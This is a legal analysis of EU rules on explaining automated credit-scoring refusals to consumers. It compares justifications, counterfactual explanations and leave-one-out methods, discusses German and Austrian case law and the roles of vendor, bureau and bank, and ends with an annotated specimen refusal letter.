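Górski argues that borrowers need a legal justification and that a technical explanation alone cannot protect their rights. He uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how somebody reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). People expect a judge, for example, to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, rather than an account of the mental process that led to the ruling.

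He extends the comparison to credit bureaus. A Polish court can ask an expert for an opinion, but it cannot justify its judgment just by saying that the expert decided the matter. A bank that relies on an outside score should likewise give its own reasons. In the Dutch childcare benefits cases, by contrast, authorities relied on opaque risk scores because, in his words, the "computer said so".

A justification in this sense sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument that the applicant and supervisors can examine. Górski also points to EU data protection guidelines, which list the categories of data, their relevance, how the company built the profile and how it used the profile in the decision. He considers formulas and numerical weights useless to consumers and calls compliance through them a "regulatory fiction".

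A justification for the example applicant might read: "The law allows us to lend only if you are likely to repay. You owe 6,000 euros and missed a payment in the past year, and people with similar finances have defaulted on our loans more often than we can accept." The applicant could dispute the facts, the statistical claim or the lender's view of what default rate is acceptable.

He argues that the explanation must go beyond the model because Article 18(8) mentions the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. This is not very convincing, because a lender can state how a score affected a decision without justifying anything. His argument from the article's purpose is more convincing: consumers have a right to express their view and request a review, and they need arguments to use it. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it linked the explanation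 to the right to contest the decision.

Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that much of the evidence Górski cites on confusing explanations comes from lawyers who saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP, including texts with highlighted passages. This evidence does not show that borrowers would find a sentence about their income confusing, although user studies of counterfactuals have had mixed results. His criticism of formulas and weights also does not apply to such a sentence. He wants consumers to receive knowledge they can act on, and a counterfactual supplies this more directly than a legal argument does.

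A counterfactual can also expose an unlawful reason, such as age discrimination, as Górski himself accepts. The sentence about Capricorns would be strong evidence in court.

The most important reply for the GDPR is that a justification written afterwards may give respectable reasons that had nothing to do with the score, whereas the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". An appeal court can test whether the law supports a judge's result, whatever influenced the judge. But if debt had no effect on a credit score, a lender that cited debt as the reason for refusal would be making a false statement, even if debt were a sensible reason to refuse.

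The lender can check whether the applicant's debt affected the score by changing the debt in the record and seeing whether the score changes. A justification and a counterfactual explanation therefore work best together, because the justification gives reasons that the applicant can dispute and the altered records show whether those reasons affected the result.

National practice was divided before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. Górski, drawing on a review of case law by Metikoš and Ausloos, reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification of automated decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court accepted aggregate weights, which describe how much each factor counts across all cases. Aggregate weights alone would be hard to defend now, because they do not explain the individual result.

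### Leaving out one item at a time

A German court has ordered something close to a counterfactual explanation. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans, and all of them had refused her. The regional court in Bayreuth ordered the credit bureau to list the data behind each score it had sent to the banks, and to state for every item what the score would have been without it.

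If leaving out any one of several similar items makes no difference, the bureau must leave them all out together. Suppose a model subtracts the same number of points for one missed payment as for two. Leaving out either missed payment from a record with two would not change the score, and the applicant would wrongly conclude that missed payments did not matter.

The order does not specify how to leave an item out, and the method can change the answer a good deal. For the example applicant, whose score is −1.2, the lender could count the item as zero or replace it with the average applicant's value:

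| Item left out | Score with zero | Score with the average value |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | −3.6 | −0.6 |
| Debt | 0 | −0.8 |
| Missed payment | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Years in present job | −1.6 | −1.0 |

Replacing the applicant's values with zeros makes debt look decisive, because the applicant would reach the cut-off without it. Using averages instead produces changes in the score that match the SHAP values, and no single item explains the refusal.

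Unlike a single counterfactual, this kind of explanation covers every input, but it does not show the applicant how large a change would have been enough. It is therefore a sensible format for a bureau, which generally does not know the bank's cut-off.

LG Bayreuth relied on the passage in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment about how different data would have changed the result. It considered this information transparent enough because it helps people avoid actions that lower their scores, whereas a formula would be useless to them. It also doubted that competitors could rebuild the bureau's system from such answers, and thought the bureau's position depended more on the data its many customers supply. The court awarded the woman 3,000 euros in damages for her feeling of powerlessness, even though it thought a proper explanation would probably not have got her a loan. She had felt powerless because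 she could not know which data counted against her or how to behave.

The lender has to take averages from other customers' data, and Bauer and colleagues warn that reusing training data for explanations could conflict with the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, which restricts the use of personal data for new purposes. The same problem affects SHAP and counterfactual methods such as NICE that copy values from past borrowers. Bauer and colleagues think the Bayreuth order implies that such use is compatible with the original purpose, although the court did not discuss the point.

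Other applicants lose before a court considers what the explanation should contain. LG Bayreuth presumed that banks rely heavily on a score because they pay for it, and required the bureau to prove otherwise. But in OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a higher court's preliminary view in a different case, the judges refused to shift the burden of proof to the bureau when the claimant only vaguely suspected that they had lost a tenancy because of a score.

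OLG Bamberg added that Article 15(1)(h) does not entitle anyone to all the processing steps and algorithms. Counterfactuals reveal neither, so this limit does not count against them. A ruling in the Bavarian database Gesetze Bayern (2025) goes further and allows a bureau to rely on trade secrecy for its algorithm. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, an authority or court must weigh that claim case by case.

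### Element by element

The three laws use different wording, but a lender will want one explanation that satisfies all of them. Škorjanc (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of a Credit Score*, argues for a holistic approach because the laws overlap. BEUC warns that consumers should not receive fragmented or contradictory information depending on which law they cite.

The table compares the legal elements with this sentence: "If your monthly income had been 3,600 euros instead of 2,400, and everything else had been the same, we would have approved the loan."

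| Legal element | Supplied? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and concise form (all three laws) | Fully | – |
| Data used (GDPR) | Partly | Debt, missed payments, job tenure and the sources of the data |
| Logic, or procedure and principles (GDPR, directive) | Partly | How the other inputs count, and why the lender uses them |
| Risks of the processing (directive) | Not at all | Possible errors in the data or the prediction |
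| Significance and effects (GDPR, directive) | Partly | How much the score counted beside other rules or an employee's view |
| Role of the system (AI Act) | Not at all | What the system did and what people did |
| Main elements of the decision (AI Act) | Partly | The missed payment, and any reason outside the score |
| Ability to contest (GDPR, directive) | Partly | Grounds for challenging the rule, and a way to reach a reviewer |

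The rating for logic is open to dispute, because a court that read the Dun & Bradstreet judgment generously could accept the sentence as a complete explanation under the GDPR. The ratings for risks and for the role of the system are much less disputable, because the sentence contains nothing about either.

The lender could add more counterfactuals, stating that the applicant would have succeeded with no debt, with no missed payments and a debt of 4,000 euros, or with 16 years in the present job. Together with the first sentence, these name all four inputs, so the lender would have identified all the data used. But they would not show directly which factor counted most, and would give no information about risks or the employees' part in the decision.

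BEUC's list of what an explanation under Article 86 should contain supports the same conclusion. It includes the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs it used, and how these led to the outcome. A set of counterfactuals covers part of the last two items. A lender can state the purpose in half a sentence, so it has little reason to leave it out.

### Vendor, bureau and bank

Often no single company has all the information needed to explain a credit decision. A software vendor may build the model, a credit bureau may use it to calculate a score, and a bank may make the decision.

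| Information | Who normally has it |
|---|---|
| How the model works, and how well it predicts | The vendor |
| The applicant's credit record | The bureau |
| Income and other details from the application form | The bank |
| The cut-off, and rules that override the score | The bank |
| Whether an employee reviewed the case | The bank |

Three articles of the AI Act address part of this problem. Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use that include, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits and overriding a result. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority,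 and keep the system's logs. For credit scoring, all three articles apply from 2 December 2027.

Górski sets Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act aside because they govern the relationship between provider and deployer and give consumers no rights. They still affect what a consumer can learn, since a bank that bought its model can explain only what the vendor enables it to explain. The bank can find counterfactuals with a method such as NICE if it can submit altered records and read the results, but not if its contract lets it score only real applicants.

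The bank also needs the version of the model that made the decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that a company must either calculate counterfactuals when it makes the decision or archive the model to calculate them later. A log of the score alone would not be enough if an applicant asks six months later, when the vendor may have updated the software.

Article 13 is less helpful to a bank when a bureau runs the system and sells the bank only the score. The bureau is then the deployer, so the vendor's instructions go to the bureau, not the bank. Yet Article 18(8) of the directive requires the bank to explain the assessment to the consumer.

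Suppose a bureau combines the example applicant's debt and missed payment into a single number, −2.0, which the bank adds to its own points for income and job tenure. The total is still −1.2. The bank knows that −0.8 from the bureau would have been enough, but it doesn't know how the applicant could have got that number. The bureau knows that the applicant would have got −0.8 without the debt, but not that the bank would then have approved the loan. Neither company knows enough to tell the applicant, "If you had owed nothing, we would have approved the loan."

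The bank could tell the bureau its cut-off, or the bureau could let the bank test altered records. Testing would keep the cut-off confidential but make the bureau's formula easier to copy. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* suggests that a preset threshold may also have played a part in CK's case. If so, the phone operator would have been the one to know it.

The bureau can have its own duties to the applicant. An Austrian decision published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025) concerns a company that had calculated a "RiskIndicator" and passed it on. The decision found that this company had itself breached the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and access, as well as Article 14, which required it to inform the person without waiting for a request. A vendor that only supplies software and does not handle applicants' data normally owes them no explanation under the GDPR or Article 86.

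AlgoSoc suggests that it could be easier for applicants to ask a national court for a system's technical documentation, logs and instructions for use than to argue that Article 86 applies. Such a request could be worthwhile for a consumer organisation with many similar complaints, but is unlikely to be for one person who wanted a small loan.

Bauer and colleagues propose an independent intermediary that would hold companies' models and training data and send applicants reports combining SHAP values with counterfactuals. It could write the missing sentence about debt if it had both the bureau's formula and the bank's cut-off. This might help small lenders most, since they tend to depend on outside scores and may struggle to explain them. However, it would concentrate a lot of sensitive data in one place. A private intermediary also would not relieve lenders of their own duty under Article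 15, and applicants could use any discrepancy between the intermediary's explanation and the lender's against the lender.

### A specimen explanation

The letter below assumes that the applicant in the example wanted a consumer loan, that the bank fitted the scoring formula to its own past loans, and that the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. A credit bureau supplied the data on debt and missed payments but did not supply a score. "Directive" means the Consumer Credit Directive.

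| Sentence in the letter | Law it serves |
|---|---|
| Our scoring system refused your application automatically, and no employee reviewed it. | AI Act, Article 86 (role of the system); GDPR, Article 15(1)(h); directive, Article 18 |
| The system uses our past loans to estimate how likely you are to repay, and it can be wrong about an individual. | Directive, Article 18(8) (logic and risks); GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
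| It used the income (2,400 euros a month) and time in your present job (four years) that you gave us, and the debt (6,000 euros) and one missed payment in the last 12 months that [bureau] reported. | GDPR, Article 15 (data and sources); directive, recitals 56 and 57 |
| A higher income and a longer time in the job raise the score, while debt and missed payments lower it. | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (procedure and principles); directive, Article 18(8) (logic) |
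| You scored −1.2 and needed 0. | AI Act, Article 86 (main elements); GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (result) |
| Compared with people who only just qualify, the missed payment counted most against you, and the other three facts counted about a third as much each. | AI Act, Article 86 (main elements); directive, Article 18(8) (effects) |
| We use these facts because they have helped to predict who repays our loans, and the law allows us to lend only if repayment is likely. | Directive, Article 18(3) and (6) |
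| With everything else the same, we would have approved the loan if your income had been 3,600 euros a month. | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (changed data); directive, Article 18(8) (effects) |
| We would also have approved it if you had missed no payments and owed 4,000 euros. | As above |
| These figures apply only to this decision: a new job would reset your time in the job to zero, and the missed payment will stop counting after 12 months. | No express duty |
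| If a fact is wrong or you want to add something, call [name and number], and an employee will listen to you, review the decision and change it if the review supports that. | GDPR, Article 22(3); directive, Article 18(8) |
| You can complain to [data protection authority], and [organisation] offers independent debt advice. | GDPR, Article 15 (complaints); directive, Article 18 (debt advice) |

The sentence on why the bank uses these facts is a short version of the justification Górski wants, though none of the three laws clearly requires it. If a bank could not truthfully write that sentence because it had never checked whether job tenure predicts repayment, it would have a problem with Article 18(3) that explaining the decision would not fix.

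The letter gives two counterfactuals because together they mention income, debt and the missed payment, so the applicant would easily notice an error in any of them. For a model with 80 inputs, the bank would have to name the few that counted most and offer the full list of data on request. It could also leave out the numbers −1.2 and 0, which mean little to most people, and say that the application fell short of the required score.

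If an employee had taken part, the letter's first sentence would have to describe what they did, such as "An employee saw the result, checked your payslips and agreed with the refusal." For a mortgage, the letter would not refer to the Consumer Credit Directive and would be based mainly on Article 86. The bank would have no duty under that directive to offer a review, but it could keep the offer voluntarily, since a borrower who finds an error needs somebody to report it to.
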